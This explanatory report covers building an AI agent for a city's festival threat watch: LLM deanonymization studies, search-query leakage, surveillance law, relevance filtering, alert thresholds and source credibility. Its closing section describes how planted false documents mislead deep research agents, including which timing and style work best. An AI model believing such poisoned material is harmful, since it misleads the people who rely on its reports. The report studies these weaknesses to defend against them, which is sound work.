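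This assumes that the three facts are unrelated, which is rarely quite true. Still, anyone who fits all three is probably the only person who does. None of the posts was sensitive, but together they nearly identify the person. People have known about this for decades, and anonymous users were protected mostly by the hours of work it took to put the facts together.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how much of that protection is left. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search to identify the person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67% at a precision of 90%, and mostly declined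 to answer for the rest. The cost was $1 to $4 per person.

In a larger test, the system started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the threshold set for 99% precision, it found 45.1% of the matches. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying very hard to hide. They also tested how much recall depends on what people reveal, by splitting each Reddit user's posts about films into two profiles and trying to match them again. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

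The precision figures also need care, because every person in the larger test had a matching account to find. At the festival, whoever posted a threat may have no other account that the agent can see, and then any name it gives is wrong. Let *m* be the share of people who have a match at all, *r* the recall among them, *w* the share of them that the system matches to the wrong person, and *f* the share of people without a match whom it names anyway. Then, as Lermen and colleagues show,

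precision = *mr* / (*mr* + *mw* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

Precision is 99% when *r* is 45%, *w* is 0.45% and everyone has a match. If only one person in 100 has a match and *f* is 1% (both numbers are invented), precision drops to 31%, so about two in three of the people named are the wrong people.

Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic about the system. They estimate from other Reddit data that it could keep 90% precision and at least 9% recall even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. For that to hold, *f* would have to be about one in a million. The estimate may be right, but they tested only 5,000 people without a match, which is too few to establish a rate that low. A city team should treat a name from an agent as a lead, and probably a weak one.

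### What the queries give away

An agent also discloses information when it searches. The company that runs the search engine receives every query, and other services that handle the queries may log them. If the festival agent searches for the angriest trader's name, then for the trader's van, then for the refuelling times of the generators, anyone who reads those queries in order can tell whom the city suspects and of what.

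*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of leak with 1,001 research tasks. Most tasks made an agent alternate between a fictional company's private documents and public web pages. A second model acted as an eavesdropper and received only the agent's web queries, in order. The researchers counted a leak whenever the eavesdropper recovered at least part of one private fact.

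In one example, the agent searches twice for a retailer's growth in online traffic in 2020. It then reads the figure, 15%, in a private document and uses it in a third search, which is on another subject and doesn't mention the retailer. Together, the three queries reveal that the retailer's traffic grew by 15%.

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 19.1% |
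| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 39.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.9% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 63.6% | 9.7% |

Across the first five models, the better an agent was at the tasks, the more it leaked. But Gemma solved the most tasks and leaked the least, so better performance doesn't have to mean more leakage.

Training an agent only to complete tasks seems to make it leak more. When Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way, it solved 59.3% of tasks instead of 48.7%, but leaks rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. This was partly because it nearly doubled its web queries, from 3.8 to 7.4 per task, which gave the eavesdropper more to analyse. When they also penalised leaks during training, the model solved 58.1% of tasks and leaked in only 6.5%. It still made more queries than the original model (5.1 per task), but it named the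 company in 16.8% of them instead of 42.9%.

These are small models, and the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents into leaking and assumed an eavesdropper who observed everything. Real leak rates could well be lower. But on a subset of 100 tasks, switching to a stronger eavesdropper, Claude Opus 4.7, raised the untrained Qwen model's leak rate from 38.3% to 52.0%.

The more worrying result for a threat watch is that Opus could still work out what the agent was researching in 75.7% of runs after the privacy training, down from 96.3% before it. Opus graded its own guesses, so these figures may be too high. Even so, an agent can leave a company's name and figures out of its queries much more easily than it can hide what it is researching. At the festival, the sensitive fact is that the city is looking into a particular trader.

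### What US and UK law allow

In the US, whether someone may open a page depends largely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated access as either open or closed to a person. A federal appeals court then held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting public profiles probably doesn't break the act, although a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The Supreme Court's approach is hard to apply to a page left open by mistake, because anyone can reach the page even though its owner didn't intend that.

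Separate rules cover what public bodies may collect and keep about people. Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies collect publicly available information about Americans under procedures that the attorney general approves. In 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence added a framework for data that agencies buy, with extra safeguards for sensitive datasets. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their right to free speech, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement.

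A city is more likely to be subject to 28 CFR Part 23, a federal regulation that applies to criminal intelligence databases that receive certain federal grants. It allows an entry on a person only if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime, so an agent that added everyone who posted something angry would violate it. The regulation also requires entries to be deleted within five years unless a review finds that they are still justified.

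Under the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018, personal data stays protected after someone publishes it, so a council needs a lawful basis to collect posts and may collect only what its purpose requires. Parliament amended these laws in 2025 without exempting public data. Opening a page can also be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 if the person responsible knows that the access is unauthorised. This test is hard to apply when an agent chose the page and no person knew about it until later.

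The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 also regulates surveillance. According to the Home Office's code of practice, a first look at a public profile is unlikely to need authorisation, but systematically recording what one person posts may count as directed surveillance. For that, a council in England and Wales needs a magistrate's approval and, in most cases, a suspected offence that carries at least six months in prison. The festival agent could reach the point of directed surveillance within minutes if it returned to the trader's profile every time it ran out of other leads.

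### Limits and what they cost in recall

The simplest limit is a list of permitted sources. It is easy to explain to the public and to audit, but the agent misses every threat on an unlisted site. The team can catch some of these threats by letting the agent propose new sites for a person to approve, though this adds a delay.

Software outside the model should enforce the agent's rules where it can. When Gurung and colleagues added a warning about leaks to their agents' prompts, Gemma's leak rate fell from 9.7% to 1.9%, but StepFun's stayed at about 40%. A filter between the agent and the network works the same way with any model. It can block certain addresses, stop the agent from creating accounts and remove private details from queries. It will sometimes block a legitimate page, and the log should then record a lookup error, not a search that found nothing.

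Gurung and colleagues also tested how such filters affect leaks and task success. Removing every name from the untrained Qwen model's web queries cut leaks from 34.0% to 3.8%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 48.7% to 42.5%. Removing only the names that the agent had met in private documents cut leaks to 11.6% with no measurable loss of success. The narrower filter looks better, though it would hinder the agent more in the festival case than in these tests. The trader's name is in the city's own files, so the agent couldn't search for it or follow that lead.

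A search budget limits how much the agent can collect, and Liu and Zhu's estimate suggests that a cap of 20 searches can reduce performance only modestly on questions with known answers. But a cap on total searches is an imprecise way to protect privacy, because 20 searches about one person intrude much more than 20 searches spread over 20 websites. A separate, smaller budget for each named person would limit that intrusion better.

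The team could also require approval before the agent searches for anyone by name or username. The main drawback is delay. If the agent finds the trader at three in the morning and nobody answers until eight, five of the 72 hours are lost. The rule could also hold up searches that clear people. A username search cleared the drummer, who might otherwise have ended up in an alert. An on-call officer who can approve a search within a few minutes would largely avoid both problems.

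Retention limits don't hinder the agent during the 72-hour watch, as long as it keeps its material until the watch ends. But if the city then deletes every post that led to no alert, next year's agent can't detect that an angry poster was also angry this year, and nobody can check what this year's agent wrongly discarded. Keeping everything would allow both, but the city would then hold a file on thousands of people who did nothing but post about a festival. A compromise is to delete most of the rejected posts soon after the festival and keep a random sample, with names removed, for a few more weeks so that analysts can check it for missed threats.

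## How the agent decides what is relevant and when to raise an alert

The festival agent read ten posts from people who intended harm but raised no alert for two of them. It was allowed to read both, but they were missed by the filter, the part of the system that decides what happens to an item once the agent has it.

### From a new post to an alert

Suppose someone writes "somebody should put a match to those generators" in the food traders' forum thread. A typical filter handles the post in five steps:

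1. Software extracts the text, time and account name, and checks whether it already has a copy.
2. The language model compares the text with the requirement, "credible threats to the festival over the next 72 hours".
3. The model gives the post a score, here 62 out of 100.
4. The software drops everything below 40 and ranks the rest, so it keeps this post.
5. The software sends an alert for anything above 70, so this post doesn't trigger one.

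The post is now in a ranked list that an analyst might not read before Saturday. Simpler agents don't use numbers. The model just writes "not relevant" in its reasoning and moves on. These agents still have a threshold, but nobody can see it or adjust it directly.

Large systems put faster filters in front of the language model. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes one for computer-security logs. Each day, simple detectors went through 422,509 events and picked out 4,732 signals. The system combined these into alerts, sent 85 to a language model and let 21 rare, severe signals bypass it. Gemini 4 kept 26 of the 85. It took 6.1 seconds per decision, while the detectors took 11 microseconds per event. At that rate, Gemini 4 would have needed about 30 days to read one day of logs event by event. The filtering saves time, but the model cannot catch anything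 the detectors miss.

People do most of the filtering at South Korea's disease control agency, which watches the world's news for outbreaks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*, report that the agency received 99,945 items in five months of 2023. Trained staff picked out 2,844 as signals and, after checking them, kept 425 as possible threats to public health in South Korea. The 425 did not include five events that the World Health Organization (WHO) had posted. These omissions may not be mistakes, because Kim and colleagues suggest that national and international standards differ, and an outbreak can be relevant to the WHO's requirement but not to South Korea's.

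### What a lower threshold costs

The table shows what the festival team might get from different alert thresholds. All its figures are invented, and the row for 70 repeats the earlier count.

| Threshold | Real threats flagged | False alarms | Precision | One alert every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 of 10 | 20 | 20% | 2.9 hours |
| 70 | 8 of 10 | 100 | 7% | 40 minutes |
| 50 | 9 of 10 | 500 | 1.8% | 8.5 minutes |
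| 30 | 10 of 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 2 minutes |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 finds one more threat but adds 400 false alarms. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 33 hours.

In principle, the team can work out the right threshold from the costs. Let *p* be the probability that a post is a real threat, *M* the cost of missing a threat and *F* the cost of a false alarm. An alert is worth sending when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

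*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a threat is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the agent should alert the team to any post with more than a 0.2% chance of being a real threat. This rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, and a score of 70 out of 100 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance that the threat is real.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, and sampled 1,247 security alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. Five agents, each built differently on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, investigated every alert and voted to dismiss it or pass it to an analyst. If one vote had been enough to pass an alert on, analysts would have received 199 of the attack alerts and 143 false alarms.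 If all five votes had been required, analysts would have received 32 attack alerts and no false alarms.

### How models compare with human assessors

Most research on relevance judgements uses collections from TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. Its assessors grade how well a passage answers a query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfect). Researchers then ask a model to grade the same passages and usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

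κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction for chance matters when most items are irrelevant. Two people who each keep a random 10% of posts will agree on 82% of them, mostly because both reject the same posts. If two people who each keep 10% agree on 91%, κ is only 0.5.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on up to 3,498 pairs of queries and passages. With a neutral prompt, the models' agreement with human assessors ranged from 0.33 to 0.50 on a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses. All seven models that answered without extended reasoning were more lenient than the human assessors on average. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias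 Analysis* (2026) notes that human assessors are also inconsistent with one another, so the models' errors don't account for all of the disagreement.

In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), a model's grade differed from the human grade by at least two levels for 1,009 of 4,412 query-passage pairs, and the model's grade was higher in 92.2% of those cases. Some of the overrated passages were on the right subject but lacked the requested detail. A filter for threats to a festival would make the same error if it kept an article about crowd safety that contained no threat.

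Small models inflate relevance grades even more. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On the four-grade scale, they graded 45–67% of passages higher than the assessors did and only 5–12% lower. The models' confidence didn't help identify the errors. On one set of passages, Gemma averaged 98.9% confidence when it wrongly called a passage relevant and 98.7% when it was right. A team that used this confidence as its threshold would remove almost as many good items as bad ones.

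Yu, Li and their co-workers also rewrote passages without changing the meaning, and found that shorter versions got lower grades. Threats are often a single line of slang, so this error could matter more at the festival than general leniency does, because a filter that overrates long articles about the festival can still underrate the one post that the team needs.

A model can also agree well with human judges on average and still perform poorly on a particular requirement. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a large earlier comparison in which human and model labels produced nearly the same overall ranking of search systems but agreed less on individual topics. The average is enough for someone buying a search engine, but the festival team has only one topic, so it needs to test the filter on posts about its own festival.

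### The wording of the requirement as a hidden threshold

Asking the agent for "credible threats" will probably produce fewer alerts than asking for "anything that could put visitors at risk", even if the alert threshold stays at 70. The wording changes the scores, which has the same effect as moving the threshold.

Even wording unrelated to the requirement can do this. Zhang and Li kept the grading instructions identical and changed only the politeness of the text around them, from "Don't waste my time with explanations" to effusive gratitude. DeepSeek V4 Flash became stricter at both extremes. Its κ rose from 0.43 to 0.48, apparently because stricter grading happened to be closer to the assessors', not because the model got better at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Most of the other models barely changed, but one of three equally polite prompts cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's κ from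 0.45 to 0.27, a drop that its tone doesn't explain.

Results can vary more when different people write the prompt. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) gave the same guidelines to 15 researchers and 15 language models, asked each to write a prompt for judging relevance, and ran the 24 usable prompts. When GPT-4o made yes-or-no judgements, the model-written prompts gave an average κ of 0.43 with little variation, while the human-written ones averaged 0.27 and varied widely, even though all the people had published research on search. Two competent officers who write a prompt for the same requirement could therefore end up with quite different filters.

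The choice of model also affects the balance between catching threats and raising false alarms. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) tested different models in the same process for sorting suspicious software and found that they differed substantially in how much malware they caught, how much harmless software they cleared and how often they referred a case to a person. An update to the festival agent's model could therefore change how many alerts the team gets, even if nobody changes the settings.

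Arabzadeh and Clarke found that one standard prompt did well across their models on graded judgements, perhaps because it splits relevance into parts instead of leaving the model to interpret the word. As a partial remedy, the festival team could ask the model separately whether a post expresses an intention to harm, whether it concerns this festival and whether it refers to the next three days. The team could then rerun a fixed set of old posts after every change of wording or model, and compare how many the filter keeps each time.

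### CyberThreat-Eval and its 488 articles

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter on tasks from the daily work of intelligence analysts at a large technology company. The tasks follow the three stages of that work: triage, deep search and drafting.

Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4o, o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that they had trained further on the company's security data.

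| Stage | Task | Results across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Accept or reject 488 articles | Recall 91–100%, precision 27–40% |
| Triage | Give a priority from 1 to 5 | Matched the experts 55–60% of the time |
| Deep search | Find pages that add to 55 articles | 3.5 useful pages per article for GPT-4o, 3.0 for o3-mini, under 0.4 for the further-trained models |
| Drafting | Extract traces of an attack, such as malicious addresses | Precision 69–88% |
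| Drafting | Identify the attackers' techniques | Precision 18–35%, recall 14–23% |
| Drafting | Explain who attacked, and how | Accuracy out of 5: 1.5–3.7 for who, 3.5–4.6 for how |

GPT-4o graded the explanations in the last row, using criteria that experts had refined until they agreed with more than 95% of its verdicts.

For triage, the paper gives only rates, but all of them fit a total of 99 relevant articles. The counts below are derived from the published rates on that basis:

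| Model and what it read | Accepted | Relevant | Irrelevant | Relevant but dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short description | 273 | 98 | 175 | 1 |
| o3-mini, short description | 226 | 90 | 136 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, full article | 326 | 99 | 227 | 0 |
| o3-mini, full article | 242 | 92 | 150 | 7 |

Using short descriptions, GPT-4o saved the analysts from reading 215 of 488 articles but wrongly rejected one that they needed. o3-mini would have saved them from reading another 47 but wrongly rejected eight more. Both models accepted more articles when they read the full text, perhaps because a longer text contains more reasons to accept it. Further training on the company's data didn't help GPT-4o, whose precision on short descriptions fell from 36% to 34%.

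Triage at this level of accuracy is good enough when analysts read everything the model accepts, as they do here, but not for sending alerts. GPT-4o accepted 45% of the irrelevant articles. Threats at the festival are much rarer than relevant articles were in this test, so the same error rate there would produce about 4,500 false alarms.

The company's analysts use a fuller system that checks a model's output against outside databases and adds experts' feedback to its prompts. According to the paper's text, this system raised precision on traces of attacks by 26 percentage points, but the paper's own results show gains of only 2 to 5 points. Written explanations improved more. One analyst was impressed that the system had found a security weakness the analyst had missed after reading several articles.

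GPT-4o and o3-mini are old models, and newer results on similar tasks are mixed. In the security-log system that used Gemini 4, only two or three of the 42–47 alerts that reached analysts each day were false. That is far better than 36% precision, but detectors had already removed nearly everything harmless before the model ran. Zhang and Li's results suggest that the 2026 models are still lenient.

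### When the filter drops too much

Some filters have the opposite problem and dismiss too much. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, each of the five kinds of agent dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Unlike the models in CyberThreat-Eval, these agents had to search for supporting evidence, and often they found none. The ReAct agent, which used the loop of reasoning and searching described earlier, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches came back empty and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. The two studies may differ so much because models treat a text about the right subject as worth keeping, but treat an empty search as a reason to dismiss the alert.

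When one type of agent reviewed its own decisions, it changed 95 of them, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79 new ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA that makes alerts harder to dismiss. One agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third closes the alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search was thorough enough. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other agents. Since 18.0% of all alerts came from the attack, nearly all of the extra work was justified.

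The result warrants some caution because Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts. The sample was also easier to classify than it sounds, because two web-server rules had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that passed on everything from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts. No such shortcut exists at the festival, where real threats and jokes often use the same words.

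Medical researchers have seen both kinds of error when using models to screen studies for systematic reviews. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, GPT-4o kept every study it marked "yes" or "maybe". It let through 96 studies too many but kept all 13 that the human reviewers finally chose. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026), two Llama models found only 67.5% and 80% of the eligible studies, too few for them to exclude anything on their own. A model that saves a lot of reading may do so by dropping relevant material. Among the three models in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026), the one that cut the screening work most also found the smallest share of the relevant studies.

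A "maybe" category would suit the festival agent too. It could put uncertain posts in a queue for the next shift instead of either raising an alert or ignoring them.

### Deciding while the posts are still arriving

Unlike a researcher, who can wait until all the articles are in, the festival agent must decide as each post arrives whether it reports something new, repeats something known, or adds to a story that isn't clear yet.

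To decide whether a post describes a new event, the agent usually compares it with the events already on file. If the post is similar enough to one of them, the agent adds it to that event. Otherwise, it opens a new one. If the similarity threshold is too strict, 40 reposts of one rumour become 40 alerts. If it is too loose, the agent treats separate threats by two people against the north gate as one event, and the second threat doesn't get its own alert. *The Course of News Events* (2026) matches news to disasters by country and date, and acknowledges that this may merge separate landslides that happen close together.

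The agent also has to work out what kind of event it is reading about. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, asked models to sort 2,000 events in Nigeria and Cameroon into six types, such as protests, riots and battles. Four small general-purpose models got 62–79% right, and two models trained on African conflict data got 94–97%. Raw posts would probably be harder to sort, because these models worked from tidy descriptions in ACLED, a database of political violence and protest whose staff had already checked the facts.

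Recent information is also incomplete, which can make danger seem to be fading. In *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) downloaded the ACLED database every week to see when African events first appeared in it. The database contained 445 events for the week of 17 June 2024 at the end of that month, and 870 by December. More than half of all events appeared within two weeks. Events tended to appear sooner if they were deadlier and later if they occurred in countries with tighter control of information.

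Much of that delay comes from ACLED's human coding and weekly releases, so an agent that reads posts directly will be faster. But it still has to wait for people to write posts and for sites to deliver them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* used its security logs to test the effect of late and missing data. Recall for one detection method fell from 62.3% to 57.9%, and its median delay rose from 2.7 to 5.3 seconds. At the festival, the agent should give less weight to a lack of reports from the last hour than to a lack of reports from an hour yesterday, because yesterday's reports have had time to arrive.

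### An early alert or a verified one

Waiting brings more evidence but leaves less time to act. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection, and a standard solution is to keep a running total of evidence called CUSUM:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), with an alert when *S*ₜ ≥ *h*

ℓₜ is the logarithm of how much likelier the latest observation would be if there were a threat than if there were none. Worrying posts raise the total, quiet hours lower it, and it can't go below zero. The threshold *h* sets the balance between speed and false alarms.

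Suppose a worrying post about the north gate adds 2.1 to the score and each quiet hour subtracts 0.3 (both numbers are invented). If the alert threshold *h* is 2, the first post triggers an alert. If *h* is 3.5, the agent waits for a second post, which must come within about two hours. The higher threshold prevents an alert when one person posts a joke, but it also delays the warning about a lone attacker, and the agent may never raise an alert if no second post follows in time.

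A better detector can raise an alert sooner without raising more false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used a learned version of CUSUM to detect when a model starts making things up. In the cases it caught, the learned detector needed 11–13 tokens (words or parts of words), while a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate needed 31.

How long an agent should wait before raising an alert depends on the job. *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025) trains an agent to decide when it has read enough posts to call something a rumour. The training penalises waiting lightly and a wrong early verdict heavily. For a bomb threat an hour before the gates open, waiting should probably carry the larger penalty.

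There are few real figures on how much time early detection saves. Kim and colleagues found that the Korean agency spotted eight outbreaks an average of 20 days before the WHO posted them (range 5 to 41). That average covers only the agency's successes and leaves out seven other events that it learned of from the WHO's own site.

The festival team can use different alert rules for severe and minor reports. The agent could send severe but unconfirmed reports at once, marked "unverified", and hold minor ones until it had a second source. Each early alert would need a follow-up that confirms or withdraws it. Without one, the duty officer may still be guarding the north gate on Sunday because the agent took a joke on Friday for a real threat.

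### What analysts' clicks teach the filter

Many filters learn from their users. If analysts open an alert, the system treats similar posts as more relevant, and if they ignore it, as less relevant. This adapts the filter to the team, but the system gets feedback only on what it showed. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that retraining on such feedback amplifies the gaps in the data. Testing the system on the same feedback compounds the problem, because the test then has the same gaps.

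A small preference can grow quickly this way. Suppose half of the festival alerts concern protesters and half concern traders, and analysts open 60% of the protester alerts and 40% of the trader alerts. If the system sets each kind's share of the next batch in proportion to the clicks, the ratio of protester alerts to trader alerts grows by half with each new batch. Protester alerts make up 88% of the fifth new batch and 98% of the tenth. The analysts would still open 40% of the trader alerts, but they hardly get any.

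Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated a more realistic version with shopping data from Amazon and listening data from Last.fm. Simulated users sometimes took a recommendation and sometimes chose for themselves, and the system retrained regularly on their choices. When the share of accepted recommendations was held fixed, the variety of what each user consumed fell over time under every recommendation method tested. Comparing users at the end of the simulation could suggest the opposite, because those who accepted more recommendations sometimes had more varied choices than those who accepted fewer. The simulation didn't include analysts, who may resist the effect because their job is to look for surprises, but even they can't click on surprising items that the filter has removed.

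Written feedback carries more information than clicks. An analyst may ignore an alert because it is irrelevant, because a colleague has already dealt with it, or because the shift is ending, and a click log doesn't record which reason applied. The experts in Chen and colleagues' company write comments and corrections, which give the system the reason something was wrong. However, they comment on finished drafts, long after the workflow has removed rejected articles.

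The festival team could limit how far the filter narrows by treating unopened alerts as unknown instead of irrelevant, and by reserving a few places in each batch for randomly chosen posts from below the threshold. With ten real threats in 10,000 posts, these extra posts will almost never include one. They mainly give the filter feedback on the kinds of post it has stopped showing. Analysts can estimate how much the filter has missed by checking a larger random sample of discarded posts.

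## How an agent judges sources, and how false reports get through

A post that describes a threat to the festival can pass the filter even if it is false. Suppose a forum user writes that somebody has stolen gas canisters from a food trader's van and plans to use them at the north gate. The post fits the requirement, so it should pass the filter, and the agent must then decide whether to believe it.

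### How analysts grade a report

Many intelligence services and police forces grade reports using a scheme known as the Admiralty code. They give each report a letter for the reliability of its source, based mainly on the source's record, and a number for the credibility of its content, based mainly on how well it fits with other information.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the item |
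|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: no basis for judging | 6: no basis for judging |

The grades are separate because reliable sources sometimes pass on false reports and unreliable ones are sometimes right. If a police press officer repeats the canister rumour but the trader says that nothing is missing, an analyst might grade the report B4. An anonymous account created yesterday has no track record, so it gets an F, but its photo of a broken van lock could still get a 2 if the van and the lock match the trader's own pictures.

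A single trust score might put both reports in the middle, although they call for different actions. For the B4 report, the team should ask the police where they heard the rumour, and for the F2 report, it should find out who took the photo.

### What an agent uses instead

Deep research agents, which search the web at length and write a report with citations, rarely produce grades like these. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 34 studies, found that most systems leave the model to judge credibility implicitly, based on how authoritative a source seems, whether other sources agree with it, and how recent it is.

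*From Search to Decision* (2026) separates three questions that an agent can confuse when it judges sources this way: whether a passage supports a claim, whether there is enough evidence, and whether the source deserves trust. An agent can answer the first question correctly and still be badly wrong. The forum post fully supports the sentence "somebody has stolen gas canisters" even if no theft took place.

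Models have fairly consistent preferences between sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 older open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations. The facts in each pair were equally plausible, and each was attributed to an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

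This is a reasonable default for looking up a company's headquarters. It is less suitable for a threat watch, because evidence that someone plans to harm festival visitors is more likely to appear in a post from an obscure account than in a government press release.

Asking the model for an explicit grade may not solve the problem. When Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, the models' answers contradicted their behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. An agent could therefore grade an anonymous account "F" in its log and still rely heavily on that account.

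Technical-looking writing also earns trust, even when its content is impossible. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace conversation in which four sources gave estimates of a number, such as the share of customers that a company keeps. In one version, a source that disagreed with the others described a plausible method and reported a 95% confidence interval, a range meant to express the uncertainty in an estimate. The interval was 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. For a share near 75%, the width should be about

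2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The reported interval was therefore almost 60 times too narrow. When the models reviewed this claim alone, they identified the error at least 95% of the time, but when they weighed it against other sources, they mostly accepted it. Across three subject areas, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method increased a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. Some models called the interval suspicious in their reasoning but still gave the source substantial weight.

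Telling the models to check the numbers made them rely less on impossible statistics, but usually less on valid ones too. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the instruction did not make any model selectively discount impossible statistics. That seems slightly too strong for Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenter), the instruction lowered Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.24 and on valid ones by only 0.05.

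Teams can test for this kind of failure using the criteria in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026). When sources conflict, the agent must name them and state which position each one supports. It fails if it reaches a confident conclusion from weak sources without having found an authoritative one.

### What one false document can do

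Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how often false documents change an agent's conclusions. They took 100 research tasks and prepared a false conclusion for each, for example, that a chemistry program had gained a feature it doesn't have. They checked that each conclusion was false, generated documents to support it, and added them to the material the agents could search. They didn't put any of the documents on the public web.

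The study tested seven configurations. Six paired one of two open-source research frameworks, DeerFlow or WebThinker, with one of three models, and the seventh was Google's Gemini Deep Research. A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

Without a false document, none of the six open-source configurations endorsed the false conclusion in any report. With one false document, they endorsed it in an average of 54.7% of reports. Adding more made little difference, with averages of 61.0% for three documents and 58.3% for five. Gemini Deep Research endorsed the false conclusion less often with one false document, in 27% of reports, but this rose to 54% with three.

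The averages below are for the open-source configurations, with up to three false documents per run:

| What varied | Reports that endorsed the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Position in the search results | Top 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |
| When the documents appeared | First search 40.5%, later searches 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |
| Apparent authority of the publisher | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
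| Style | Research paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |

Position probably matters most when an agent stops reading early, which would explain why two findings seem to conflict. Xiao and Yu found that agents often adopted whichever answer came first, but those agents often left the other document unopened. Zhu and colleagues, whose agents received ten results per search, found that position had only a small effect.

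Timing mattered far more. An agent that finds a false document early may drop it or find evidence against it, but one that finds it just before writing has no searches left to check it. This is a particular risk in a threat watch, where the newest post often triggers the alert. The festival agent should therefore run at least one more search after finding the evidence that pushes an item over the threshold.

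A low rate of misled reports doesn't necessarily indicate good judgement, because some agents never found the false documents. Zhu and colleagues separate the two:

share of reports misled = share of runs that found a false document × share of those runs that endorsed it

WebThinker with the model Intern-S1-Pro found a false document in 72% of runs and endorsed the document's conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55% of all runs. With Qwen3.5-397B, it found one in 98% of runs and endorsed the conclusion in 51.0% of those, or 50% of all runs. The overall rates are similar, but WebThinker rejected the false documents it found about twice as often with Qwen.

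Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all labelled as misleading when asked to check each document on its own. Because of this selection, the labels don't measure how well models spot falsehoods in general. But the agents still fell for documents that models could recognise as false, much as in Pradhan and Goley's experiment.

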